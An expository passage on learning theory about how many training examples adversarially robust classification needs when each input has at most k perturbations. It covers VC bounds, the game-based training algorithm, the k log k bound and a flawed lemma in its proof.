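# How many samples robust classification needs when the adversary has finitely many perturbations

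## Learning from samples and the robust error

Adversarially robust classification is a machine learning problem in which a learner receives labelled examples and must produce a classifier, a rule that assigns one of two labels to every input. The classifier must correctly label both an input and every altered version of it that an adversary may choose. The alterations are usually small. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) mentions imperceptible noise in a photograph and small stickers on a traffic sign, either of which can make an image classifier err. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) recount that work on such adversarial examples grew quickly after papers on image classification in 2013 and 2015. The attacks now include prompts that jailbreak language models.

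Learning theorists study how many training examples the learner needs. They have long known that this number depends on how rich the family of candidate classifiers is. A newer question is whether it must also grow with k, the largest number of altered versions that any single input has.

### Samples, errors and the PAC criterion

Let x be an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of D numbers, and let y be its label, either +1 or −1. The learner sees a sample of m pairs (x, y) drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution P. The true error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) differs from y on a new pair drawn from P. Its training error is the fraction of the m sample pairs that h labels incorrectly. The learner can compute the training error, but the true error is what matters once the classifier is in use.

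No learner can guarantee a true error of zero. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and even a typical sample leaves many rules that agree on all m pairs but differ elsewhere. Probably approximately correct learning (PAC learning), which goes back to Leslie Valiant and to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, allows a failure probability δ for the first problem and an excess error ε for the second. Given a hypothesis class H, such as all linear rules or all neural networks of one architecture, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, output a classifier whose true error is at most ε above that of the best member of H. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner achieves this for every distribution P.

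In the realizable setting, some member of H has true error zero, so the learner must get its error below ε. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such member, and the learner must come within ε of the lowest true error in H. If the best member errs on 8% of inputs and ε is 2%, the learner has to reach 10%. The obvious method in both settings is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the member of H with the fewest training errors.

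### Counting labellings

Vapnik and Chervonenkis considered how H can label finitely many points, because most useful classes are infinite and their size doesn't indicate how many examples learning requires. H shatters a set of s points if the classifiers in H realise all 2^s labellings of those points. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

Two classes on a line illustrate d. A threshold classifier labels every point at or to the right of some number t as +1, and the rest as −1. Thresholds shatter any single point, since t can lie on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because no threshold gives +1 to the left point and −1 to the right one, so d = 1. An interval classifier gives +1 inside some interval and −1 outside. Intervals shatter any two points, but they cannot produce the pattern +1, −1, +1 on three points, so d = 2. The input dimension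 D is 1 in both cases because it depends on the inputs, not the class.

The growth function Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that H produces on m points. On ten points thresholds produce 11 labellings and intervals 56, out of 1,024 conceivable ones. The Sauer–Shelah lemma turns the VC dimension into a bound on this count: for m ≥ d,

Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718.

For ten points the right-hand side is about 27 for thresholds and 185 for intervals. The bound is loose, but how it grows with m matters more than its exact value. The number of labellings doubles with every new point up to m = d, and after that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree d.

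### From the growth function to uniform convergence

If we fix a single classifier before seeing the data, its training error is an average over m independent trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With ε = 0.1, 185 examples bring this probability below 5%.

A learner, however, chooses its classifier after seeing the sample. In a large class, some classifiers will have a low training error by luck, and ERM tends to select those. The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are within ε of each other for all members of H at once. The true error of ERM's choice is then at most 2ε above that of the best member of H, because its true error is at most ε above its training error, its training error is no higher than the best member's, and the best member's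 training error is at most ε above that member's true error.

To prove uniform convergence, Vapnik and Chervonenkis imagined a second sample of m pairs and compared the error on the two samples. Only 2m inputs then matter, and on these H has at most Π(2m) different behaviours, however many members it has. This leads to the inequality

Pr[some h in H has training and true error more than ε apart] ≤ 4 · Π(2m) · exp(−mε²/8).

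Intervals have d = 2, so the Sauer–Shelah bound gives Π(2m) ≤ (em)². With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is then at most 4(em)²·exp(−m/800). At m = 10,000 this is about 11,000, which is useless as a bound on a probability, but at m = 22,000 it is below 0.02. The bound eventually tends to zero because a finite d keeps the growth function at most polynomial in m, and the exponential factor shrinks faster than any polynomial grows. If H shattered sets of every size, Π(2m) would be 2^(2m), the product would grow with m, and no sample would be large enough for the argument to work.

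### The classical rates

Up to constant factors, the optimal sample complexity for a class of VC dimension d is

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting,
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

The difference between ε and ε² is large in practice. It takes fewer examples to rule out an error set that the sample misses entirely than to rule out a small discrepancy between two frequencies. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) states a version of the classical realizable bound with explicit constants, in which the probability that some member of H fits all m examples and still has true error above ε is at most 2(13/ε)^(2d)·exp(−εm/4). For intervals and ε = 0.1, 1,000 examples bring this bound below 1%. The inequality of the previous paragraphs required more than twenty times as many.

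The lower bounds are also old. As listed in Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), they show that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples and at least ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ), for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. In the realizable setting, ERM comes close to these bounds, since it needs at most on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Hanneke removed the factor log(1/ε) with a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. A much simpler vote is enough. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy split the sample into three equal blocks, take for each block any classifier from H that makes no error on it, and let the three classifiers vote.

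ERM already attains the agnostic rate, though only if one ignores how good the best member of H is. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, showed that ERM loses a factor when the best error b is small but not zero. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, then gave a learner whose true error exceeds b by at most a constant times

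√(b(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

When b = 0, only the second term remains, and solving for m gives the realizable rate. If b is instead a fixed positive constant, the square-root term dominates and gives the agnostic rate.

An optimal rate in this literature describes how m scales with d, ε and δ, and is not a recommended sample size. The constant in the theorem of Rawal and Zhivotovskiy is 10^7, so for intervals with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the theorem requires about 660 million examples, while the older bound with the extra logarithm requires 1,000.

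### Perturbations and the robust error

The adversary enters through a perturbation map U. To each input x it assigns a perturbation set U(x), the altered versions of x among which the adversary may choose at test time. The learner knows the map. For images a common choice is the set of all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small ρ. That set is infinite if pixel values are real numbers; a list of k specific alterations is a finite one. The robust error of h is the probability that h errs somewhere in the perturbation set:

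R(h) = Pr[some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y].

The label y is the same for every point in U(x), so choosing U means assuming that none of these perturbations changes the correct label. If U(x) contains only x, the robust error is the ordinary true error and everything above still applies.

A classifier can have a low true error and a high robust error. For example, suppose that 90% of inputs have the label −1 and are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while the rest have the label +1 and are uniformly distributed between 10 and 11. The adversary may leave an input alone or shift it by 2 in either direction, so U(x) = {x − 2, x, x + 2} and k = 3. The threshold at t = 1.5 classifies every unaltered input correctly, so its true error is zero. But shifting a negative input right by 2 moves it past the threshold, so the robust error is 90%. A classifier that always predicts −1 has a lower robust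 error, 10%, even though it misclassifies every positive input.

This outcome is avoidable, because the class contains the threshold at t = 5, which has robust error zero. However, both thresholds make no training errors on any sample, so ERM can return either one, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) fixes the criterion by choosing the member of H that makes the fewest robust training errors, where a sample pair (x, y) counts as an error if the classifier is wrong anywhere in U(x). In the example, RERM must place t more than 2 to the right of the largest negative input in the sample and at least 2 to the left of the smallest positive one. Even if it places t as low as this allows, the adversary can succeed only on negative inputs above the largest one in the sample. With 90 negative inputs in the sample, the expected robust error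 is about 1%.

Adversarial training, the most widely used practical defence, approximates RERM. It searches for perturbations of the training inputs on which the current model errs and adjusts the parameters to fit them. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats it as a heuristic for RERM. It is only approximate because the search may miss the worst perturbation, and the optimiser usually works with a smooth substitute for the count of errors and may not reach its minimum.

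We can analyse whether RERM generalises by repeating the earlier argument with a different class of functions. Each h in H defines a function on labelled examples that equals 1 if h errs somewhere in U(x) and 0 otherwise, and these functions form the robust loss class. Montasser's 2023 thesis states that if the robust loss class has VC dimension v, then a sample of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² makes the robust training error ε-close to the robust error for all h in H simultaneously, so RERM succeeds. For thresholds with the three shifts above, v and d are both 1. In general v can be larger than d, and this gap is why the sample bound depends on the number of perturbations.

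### Proper and improper learners

A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any classifier and uses H only as the standard of comparison. ERM and RERM are proper, but a learner that outputs a majority vote over members of H is usually improper. For example, suppose three interval classifiers predict +1 on [0, 2], [4, 6] and [0, 6] respectively. Their majority vote predicts +1 on [0, 2] and [4, 6] but −1 in between, so it is not an interval classifier.

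The distinction between proper and improper learners matters little in ordinary PAC learning, because ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues point out that for some classes every proper learner needs an extra logarithmic factor of samples in the realizable setting, so the votes described above do improve on proper learners. The distinction matters more for the robust error. With infinite perturbation sets, RERM and every other proper learner can fail outright, while improper learners attain the classical rates, as Hanneke and Shaeiri proved.

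### Poisoned data and random noise

In this problem, the adversary does not alter the m training pairs drawn from P. The learner uses its knowledge of U to generate any perturbed inputs it trains on. Poisoning is a different problem, in which the adversary tampers with the training data and the test inputs may be clean. A guarantee against poisoning does not carry over to test-time perturbation, or vice versa, and Montasser's 2026 paper treats the two separately. The malicious-noise model of PAC learning, where an adversary replaces a random fraction of the training examples with arbitrary ones, is a model of poisoning.

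The agnostic setting already covers random label noise that occurs in both training and testing, since P can generate pairs with wrong labels. Random changes to the inputs lead to an average over U(x), whereas the robust error takes the worst case. In the threshold example, if the three versions of each input were equally likely, the threshold at t = 1.5 would err on 30% of inputs, compared with 90% when an adversary picks the version.

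## Perturbations that can be listed: the model, the game and the training algorithm

The theory began with adversaries that choose from a finite list of perturbations. In 2006 Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis studied classifiers that must keep working when an adversary deletes up to a fixed number of features from each test input. With 20 features and at most two deletions, each input has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 versions. In a 2015 model by Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, the adversary commits to one of k modification rules before the input appears.

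Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, let the adversary see the input before choosing how to corrupt it. Their running example is a manager who alters an employee's recorded hours to influence who gets a bonus. Seeing the input makes the adversary much stronger. With k options per input and n possible inputs, describing its choices as rules fixed in advance would take k^n rules, or 59,049 for k = 3 and n = 10. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, kept this adversary and extended the analysis from finite hypothesis classes to infinite ones with finite VC dimension. They also adapted the training algorithm to more than two labels and to regression. Their journal version is *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022).

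### What the finite model assumes

Every input x has a set U(x) of at most k perturbations. The model uses no distance between inputs, so a perturbation may look nothing like the original. The training inputs are unperturbed, and the learner can list U(x) for each of them. It may output a single classifier or a mixture, which is a weighted average of members of H used as a randomised classifier. Feige and colleagues also assume finitely many inputs and a label that depends only on the input, but the bounds below hold without either assumption.

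A grid of image rotations from −30 to 30 degrees in one-degree steps has k = 61. Lists of permitted word substitutions are also finite, but k can be enormous. A 20-word sentence with four listed synonyms for each word has 81 versions if the adversary may replace at most one word, and 5^20, about 95 trillion, if it may replace any number of words.

Sometimes a finite list can stand in for a set that is too large to list. *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of patch attacks, in which an attacker sticks a printed patch on an object. There are too many possible patch designs to list, but the places where a patch might be can be listed. Patch-Cleanser (Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a defence against these attacks, masks one block of the image and then a second block at every position in turn. If the predicted label stays the same for every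 second mask, Patch-Cleanser outputs that label, on the assumption that the first mask removed the patch. Its guarantee requires a classifier that labels the image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 mask positions there are 630 pairs, and these masked images make up U(x).

If the adversary can turn a positive and a negative input into the same altered input, every classifier errs on at least one of the two. Feige and colleagues treat each such conflict as an edge of a graph whose vertices are the inputs. They show that the lowest robust error any classifier can reach is the total probability of the graph's minimum vertex cover, which is the least probable set of inputs that includes at least one end of every edge. If the only conflict is between two inputs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the lowest error is 0.1. A deterministic classifier can always reach the lowest error, so randomising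 helps a learner only when its hypothesis class leaves out the best classifier.

### Sample size for single classifiers

When H is finite and the learner outputs one of its members, the sample bound contains no k. A classifier either survives all perturbations of an example or it doesn't, so its robust loss on that example is 0 or 1 however long the list is. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the robust error of a fixed h just as it does to the ordinary error. Adding up the failure probabilities over all members of H (a union bound) gives

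Pr[some h in H has robust training error and robust error more than ε apart] ≤ 2|H|·exp(−2mε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ once m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²). For 1,000 classifiers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, 611 examples are enough, however many perturbations each input has. RERM then returns a classifier whose robust error is within 2ε of the lowest in H.

The argument relies on counting classifiers, so it applies only to finite classes. For infinite classes, we have to count labellings of the perturbed points instead, which gives the k log k bound.

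### Sample size for mixtures

Suppose an input has three perturbations, and H contains three classifiers that each err on a different one of them. Each classifier alone has robust loss 1 on this input. A mixture that draws one of the three at random has loss 1/3 if the adversary must choose the perturbation before the draw. The majority vote has loss 0 because two of the three classifiers are right on each perturbation.

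For a mixture Q, the loss on an example (x, y) is

max over z in U(x) of Σ_h Q(h)·1[h(z) ≠ y],

where 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the average stood outside the maximum, the bound for single classifiers would carry over by averaging. It stands inside, and even a finite H has infinitely many mixtures, so the union bound over H no longer covers every possible output.

Feige and colleagues solve this by thinning. Draw N classifiers at random from the mixture and let them replace it with equal weights. At any fixed point, the thinned mixture's error rate is within ε of the original's, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in Nε². A number N of order 1/ε², times a logarithm, therefore suffices for most inputs. There are at most |H|^N thinned mixtures, and a union bound over them replaces log|H| with N·log|H|. The usual bound already has a factor 1/ε²,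 and N contributes a second one. The resulting theorem requires

(1/ε⁴)·log(|H|/δ)

examples. For the class of 1,000 classifiers above, this is about 115,000 examples even without further constants.

The theorem's bound does not depend on k, but its proof seems to require that it does. The thinning lemma compares the two mixtures at one random point, whereas the loss is the maximum over up to k points. Another union bound over the members of U(x) would cover all of them, but it would increase N by an amount of order log(k)/ε² and bring log k into the sample size. The published proof goes from one point to the maximum without this step. The correction is small for most lists, but it means that the 2015 paper does not quite establish a bound free of k for mixtures.

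### The game and the algorithm

Sample bounds don't provide a method for finding a good mixture. To find one, Feige and colleagues treat training as a zero-sum game on the m training examples. The learner chooses a mixture Q, and for each example i the adversary chooses a probability distribution p_i over U(x_i). The learner's loss is the average probability of an error. By the minimax theorem, the value of this game is the same whichever side chooses first, so it equals the lowest robust training error that any mixture can achieve.

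The learner's best response to a known adversary is simple. Once the distributions p_i are fixed, the expected error is an ordinary weighted training error on at most mk perturbed examples, and some single member of H minimises it. ERM finds that member. To approximate the whole game, the algorithm plays it repeatedly:

1. Give weight 1 to every perturbation of every training example.
2. Within each example, divide the weights by their sum to obtain the distribution p_i.
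3. Call ERM on all perturbed examples with these probabilities as weights. Let h_t be the classifier it returns in round t.
4. Multiply by 1 + η the weight of every perturbation on which h_t errs, where η is a small positive number. Leave the other weights unchanged.
5. Go back to step 2. After T rounds, output the mixture that gives each of h_1, ..., h_T probability 1/T.

With η = 1 in the example with three perturbations and three classifiers, the weights become 2, 1, 1 if ERM first returns the classifier that errs on the first perturbation. ERM then returns a different classifier, say the one that errs on the second perturbation, and the weights become 2, 2, 1. In the third round, ERM returns the remaining classifier, which makes the weights equal again. The mixture after three rounds has the optimal loss of 1/3.

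A single ERM call on the enlarged data would take less computation, and in the realizable setting it finds a classifier with no robust training errors. In the agnostic setting it can fail badly, as Ahmadi and colleagues show with an example. Their example uses thresholds on a line and 200 training examples, half of them positive, each with 100 perturbations. For 99 of the positive examples, one perturbation lies at 0. For one negative example, all 100 perturbations lie at 0. All remaining perturbations are at 0.75 for positive examples and −0.75 for negative ones. A threshold just above 0 makes 99 mistakes on the enlarged data, and a threshold just below 0 makes 100, so ERM returns the first. But those 99 mistakes fall on 99 different examples, for a robust training error of 49.5%. The threshold just below 0 makes all its mistakes on one example, so its robust training error is only 0.5%.

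The game algorithm corrects this after one round. With η = 0.05, the 99 perturbations on which the first threshold erred gain weight, which raises its weighted error from 0.99 to 1.04 examples. The other threshold's weighted error is 1, so ERM switches to it. ERM then keeps choosing this threshold because it errs on every perturbation of one example, so the update raises all their weights equally and the normalisation in step 2 cancels the increase.

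### How many ERM calls

The proof follows the total weight W_i of the perturbations of one example. It starts at k or less. If h_t errs on a share F_{i,t} of the current weight, W_i grows by the factor 1 + ηF_{i,t}. Now let L_i be the number of rounds in which the learner erred on the perturbation that fooled it most often. That perturbation alone has weight (1 + η)^{L_i} at the end, so

(1 + η)^{L_i} ≤ k·∏_t (1 + ηF_{i,t}).

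Taking logarithms and using z − z² ≤ ln(1 + z) ≤ z gives

L_i ≤ Σ_t F_{i,t} + ln(k)/η + ηT.

With η = √(ln(k)/T), the last two terms add up to 2√(T·ln k). Dividing by T and averaging over the examples turns the left-hand side into the robust training error of the final mixture. The average of F is at most the value of the game, because each h_t was a best response. The mixture is therefore within 2√(ln(k)/T) of optimal on the training sample.

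This gap is at most ε when T ≥ 4·ln(k)/ε², the count that follows from the version of the lemma in Ahmadi and colleagues. Feige and colleagues had stated a larger requirement,

T ≥ 4m·ln(k)/ε².

Because the losses are added over the m examples instead of averaged, the theorem's bound on the number of rounds has an extra factor of m. With m = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 921,000 rounds, each with one ERM call. Without the factor of m, it is about 921 rounds.

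The number of calls depended on k mostly through the factor m, the sample size. For infinite classes, the sample bound of Attias and colleagues makes m grow like k log k. The game contributes only another factor of log k, so the number of calls grows like k log² k. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) gives this rate for the earlier method.

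The number of rounds determines how close the mixture is to optimal on the m training examples, and m determines how well that performance carries over to new inputs. Running more rounds therefore does not make up for having too few examples.

Some applications need one deterministic classifier. Patch-Cleanser, for instance, compares predictions on many masked copies of the same image, and these must all be correct at once. The majority vote of h_1, ..., h_T is such a classifier. Wherever the vote errs, at least half of its members err, so its robust loss is at most twice that of the mixture. If the best robust error in H is b, Ahmadi and colleagues guarantee the vote a robust error of at most 2b + ε after 32·ln(k)/ε² calls, or about 7,400 for k = 10 and ε = 0.1. For a class of VC dimension d, their sample size is of order d(ln k)²/ε⁴, up to another logarithmic factor. When b is 8%, the guarantee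 is 16% plus ε, which is weak. Montasser interprets the algorithm as a way to build RERM from ordinary ERM in the agnostic setting, but its output is a mixture or a vote, so it is not RERM in the strict sense of choosing the best member of H.

### Starting from any non-robust learner

ERM must find the best member of H on any weighted data, including data that no member fits. In the realizable setting, Montasser and colleagues need only a PAC learner for H. They treat this learner as a black box and apply boosting in two layers.

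The inner layer takes a small set of training examples and lists all their perturbations. It trains the learner repeatedly on reweighted versions of this list, until at least 5/9 of the resulting classifiers are right on each perturbed point. For a list of 10,000 points, the boosting lemma gives an explicit count of 1,032 rounds. The inner layer then reduces the number of classifiers that vote, using a lemma from Moran and Yehudayoff. A random draw of on the order of d* classifiers changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at all points at once, so a majority is still right on every point. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension when points and classifiers swap roles. It is below 2^(d+1), and for linear classifiers it is close to d. Because the lemma covers all points at once, it could also repair the mixture bound of Feige and colleagues, with d* in place of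 log k.

The outer layer boosts again, with the inner procedure as its learner. In each round it draws a few perturbed points and passes the original examples they came from to the inner layer. It thins the final vote in the same way. One can then reconstruct the output from about d·d*² of the original examples, up to logarithmic factors. This number does not depend on k, but without the second thinning it would grow with log k. By a sample compression argument, a classifier that one can rebuild from a few training examples and that fits all the others also has low error on new inputs. The required sample size is of order d·d*²/ε, again up to logarithmic factors.

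The number of calls to the learner does depend on k. It is of order

(log m + log k)² + log(1/δ).

Montasser and colleagues also prove that no reduction of this kind can avoid the dependence on k. For every sufficiently large k, there are perturbation sets of size k such that any reduction needs at least log(k)/log(2/ε) calls for some class and some learner, even though the learner returns only classifiers from a family of VC dimension 1. The bound holds for training samples of up to k⁹/8 examples, so adding data is not a practical way to avoid it. The proof fixes the reduction and then picks the class at random, so the reduction can get information about the class only through its calls.

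The lower bound is small, at only five calls for k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1. It is also below the upper bound, which contains a squared logarithm, and it doesn't apply to a learner that can inspect H directly. It doesn't imply that robust learning needs more samples as k grows, because the sample size of the two-layer method doesn't depend on k.

### When the list is too long to write down

A method that makes few calls can still require too much computation to be practical. For the 20-word sentences with unrestricted synonym replacement, 4·ln(k)/ε² is only about 12,900 calls at ε = 0.1, but each call would have to process 95 trillion versions of every training sentence. Feige and colleagues therefore claim a running time polynomial in k, not in log k.

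Instead of listing every perturbation, adversarial training searches for one that fools the current model. Montasser and colleagues formalise this search as a mistake oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on all of U(x) or returns a perturbation that it misclassifies. A learner may have to query this oracle k times, even when the class has VC dimension 1 and ERM is available for it.

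The dependence on k disappears if H has an online learner that predicts labels one at a time and makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that some member of H labels correctly. In the realizable setting, (2M/ε)·log(M/δ) training examples suffice, and the same number bounds the calls to the learner and the queries to the oracle. For functions that output +1 when at least one of a chosen set of binary features is present, M is the number of features. With 20 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 3,040. Many simple classes, such as thresholds on a line, have no finite M. For thresholds, an opponent can always place the next point between the largest known negative input and the smallest known positive one, then declare the prediction wrong.

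## Where the factor k log k comes from

For an infinite class, a union bound over classifiers cannot supply the sample size m on which the number of ERM calls depends. Attias and colleagues gave a sample bound for such classes in their 2019 paper. For every class of VC dimension d and all mixtures over it, their theorem requires on the order of

(k·log(k)·d + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples. Apart from the factor k log k, this is the classical agnostic rate. The factor comes from a counting argument that treats the k perturbations of an input as k separate classification problems.

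### One loss class for each position

Write the perturbations of every input x as an ordered list z_1(x), ..., z_k(x). If an input has fewer than k perturbations, repeat one of them until the list is full. Any order will do, as long as we fix it before seeing the sample. At position j, a classifier h has the loss

f_{h,j}(x, y) = 1 if h(z_j(x)) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

Let F_j be the set of these functions for all h in H. Its VC dimension is at most d. To see this, suppose that F_j shatters s labelled examples, so that every pattern of errors on them comes from some h in H. The labels y_1, ..., y_s do not change, so an error pattern tells us what h predicts at each of the points z_j(x_1), ..., z_j(x_s): the label y_i where there is no error and the opposite label where there is one. Different error patterns therefore come from different labellings of these points. All 2^s patterns occur, so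 all 2^s labellings do too, which means that H shatters the s points and s is at most d. (The points must be distinct, because h cannot give two different labels to the same point.)

A classifier survives an example only if it is right at every position. Its robust loss is therefore

max(f_{h,1}, f_{h,2}, ..., f_{h,k}).

### Counting the maxima

In this formula the same h appears k times. The proof drops that restriction and allows the maximum of any k functions, one from each of F_1, ..., F_k. The set of all such maxima is the k-fold class. It contains the robust loss class, because the k functions can all use the same h.

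By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, each F_j produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m examples. The k patterns together determine the pattern of the maximum, so the k-fold class produces at most (em/d)^(dk). To shatter the m examples it would have to produce 2^m, which is possible only if

m ≤ dk·log₂(em/d).

The left side grows linearly in m and the right side only logarithmically, so the inequality must fail at some point. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth found a convenient one in 1989. If we put m = 2dk·log₂(3k), the inequality becomes

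9k ≤ 2e·log₂(3k).

This inequality is false for every k, though only narrowly at k = 1, where the two sides are 9 and about 8.6. It is also false for larger m, so the VC dimension of the k-fold class, and hence of the robust loss class, is below 2dk·log₂(3k).

For d = 10 and k = 100, the bound is 2·10·100·log₂(300), or about 16,500. The logarithm must be base 2. The natural logarithm would give about 11,400, but the inequality still holds at that value of m, so the count does not rule out that value. Solved numerically, the inequality first fails near 11,600, so the closed formula overshoots by about 40%.

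Specifying the pattern that a function from a class of VC dimension d produces on m examples takes at most d·log₂(em/d) bits. Specifying k functions this way takes up to k times as many bits, which explains the factor k. The factor log k arises because m is much larger than d. On d points, each function could contribute at most d bits, but on a sample of dk points or more it can produce more patterns, and its contribution rises to about d·log₂(k) bits.

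The bound is about 917·d for the grid of 61 image rotations. For the 20-word sentences with unrestricted synonym replacement, it exceeds nine quadrillion times d, which is too large to be useful for any conceivable training set.

### What independent choice adds

Thresholds on a line show how much the k-fold class can differ from the robust loss class. Suppose the adversary can shift an input by −2, 0 or 2, so k = 3, and there are two training examples, a negative input at 0 and a positive input at 1. The negative input has the versions −2, 0 and 2, and the positive one has −1, 1 and 3.

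If we can choose a different threshold for each position, we can classify all six points correctly. Thresholds at −1, 1 and 3 separate −2 from −1 at the first position, 0 from 1 at the second, and 2 from 3 at the third. A single threshold can't do this, because it would have to be above 2 to get the negative input right and at or below −1 to get the positive one right.

Three independent thresholds can easily produce the other three error patterns on these two examples, so the k-fold class shatters them. The k-fold class has VC dimension 2, while the robust loss class has VC dimension 1. The formula 2dk·log₂(3k) gives 19. The gap between 19 and 1 comes partly from the rough counting and partly from choosing the thresholds independently, which a real classifier can't do.

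For single classifiers the bound still holds, and RERM succeeds with a sample of order (dk·log(k) + log(1/δ))/ε². A more careful count reduces the dependence on the number of perturbations from k log k to log k. The k-fold class matters mainly because the 2019 theorem also covers mixtures, for which counting error patterns does not work directly.

### Measuring mixtures with random signs

A mixture's loss on an example can be any number between 0 and 1, so there may be infinitely many possible patterns of losses on a finite sample. For example, the probability that a mixture of thresholds predicts +1 at a point never falls as the point moves right, and mixtures can produce any increasing sequence of such probabilities at m points.

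Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measure of how closely a class can fit random noise. Toss a fair coin for each of m training examples and let σ_i be +1 or −1 according to the result. For a class F of functions on labelled examples, the Rademacher complexity is

Rad_m(F) = E[ sup over f in F of (1/m)·Σ_i σ_i·f(x_i, y_i) ],

where the expectation E is over the sample and the coin tosses, and the supremum is the largest value that functions in F can attain or approach. A class with only one function has complexity 0, since positive and negative signs cancel on average. If a class of 0/1 functions shatters every sample of size m, some member always equals 1 exactly where the sign is +1, and the complexity is 1/2. Between these extremes, a class of 0/1 functions with VC dimension v has complexity at most C·√(v/m), for some constant C.

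This measure leads directly to uniform convergence. If all functions in F have values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the training average and the true average differ by at most

2·Rad_m(F) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

for all of them at once. At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 the second term is only about 0.016, so the sample size depends mostly on how fast the Rademacher complexity shrinks.

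For the ordinary error, allowing mixtures does not change the supremum. Once the signs are fixed, the signed sum of a mixture's losses is a weighted average of its members' signed sums, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The robust loss lacks this property because it takes a maximum over positions after the averaging.

### The proof of the 2019 theorem

The proof by Attias and colleagues works around this difficulty in a chain of steps:

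1. Write the robust loss of a mixture Q as the maximum over j of the averages Σ_h Q(h)·f_{h,j}(x, y).
2. Allow a different mixture at each position, which can only enlarge the class.
3. Replace the k mixtures with k single functions, one from each F_j, without increasing the Rademacher complexity. This is the paper's Lemma 3.
4. Apply the k-fold bound, by which the resulting class has VC dimension below 2dk·log₂(3k).
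5. Conclude that the Rademacher complexity is at most of order √(dk·log(k)/m), and solve for m.

Solving the bound for m gives the theorem. This requires squaring both sides to remove the square root, so the sample size m depends on the number of perturbations k through the factor k log k and on the accuracy ε through 1/ε².

The paper presents this as an improvement on the bound of order log(|H|/δ)/ε⁴ by Feige and colleagues. The dependence on ε is better, but the new bound adds a factor of k log k. If d is about as large as log|H| and we ignore constants, the 2019 bound is smaller only when k log k is below 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, the older bound as published is therefore smaller for lists of more than about 29 perturbations, or more than about 100 if we include its missing factor of log k. However, d can be much smaller than log|H|, and the older bound gives no finite sample size for an infinite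 class.

### The mistake in Lemma 3

Attias and colleagues later acknowledged that Lemma 3 was wrong. They did not say which step fails, but the error is visible in the proof, which multiplies an inequality by the random sign σ_i. This reverses the inequality when σ_i = −1, which happens with probability 1/2.

The inequality holds because, on any one example, the maximum of several averages is at most the average of the maxima. A mixture's robust loss is therefore never higher than the average robust loss of its members. But when the sign is negative, a lower loss gives a higher signed value, so the mixture can fit the noise better than any of its members, which the lemma was meant to rule out.

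A small case with four training examples and two perturbations of each confirms that this matters. On the first perturbations, a classifier errs either on examples 1 and 2 or on examples 3 and 4. On the second perturbations, it errs either on examples 1 and 3 or on examples 2 and 4. The class H contains one classifier for each of the four combinations. For instance, the classifier that errs on the first perturbations of examples 1 and 2 and on the second perturbations of examples 1 and 3 has robust loss 1 on examples 1, 2 and 3. The other three classifiers also have robust loss 1 on exactly three examples each.

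An equal-weight mixture of the four classifiers has robust loss 1/2 on all four examples, because half of the classifiers err at every perturbed point. If all four coins give −1, the signed sum is −3 for every single classifier and −2 for the mixture. In the other 15 sign patterns, mixtures have no advantage. Averaging the largest signed sum over all 16 patterns and dividing by the four examples gives 14/64 for single classifiers and 15/64 for mixtures. Choosing the functions at the two positions independently would not help, because H already contains every combination. Allowing mixtures therefore raises the Rademacher complexity, contrary to the lemma.

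The difference in this case is small, but it means that the bound for mixtures had no valid proof. It does not show that the theorem is false. The bound for single classifiers is unaffected, because its proof never replaces a mixture with single functions.

### The repair

The corrected argument uses a theorem that Foster and Rakhlin (2019) proved in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*. The theorem applies to functions that output a list of numbers, which a second function combines into one number. The second function must be Lipschitz in the maximum norm, meaning that if every entry in the list changes by at most γ, the result changes by at most a fixed multiple of γ. Taking the maximum satisfies this condition with a multiple of 1. For example, if no position's average changes by more than 0.05, the largest average cannot change by more than 0.05 either.

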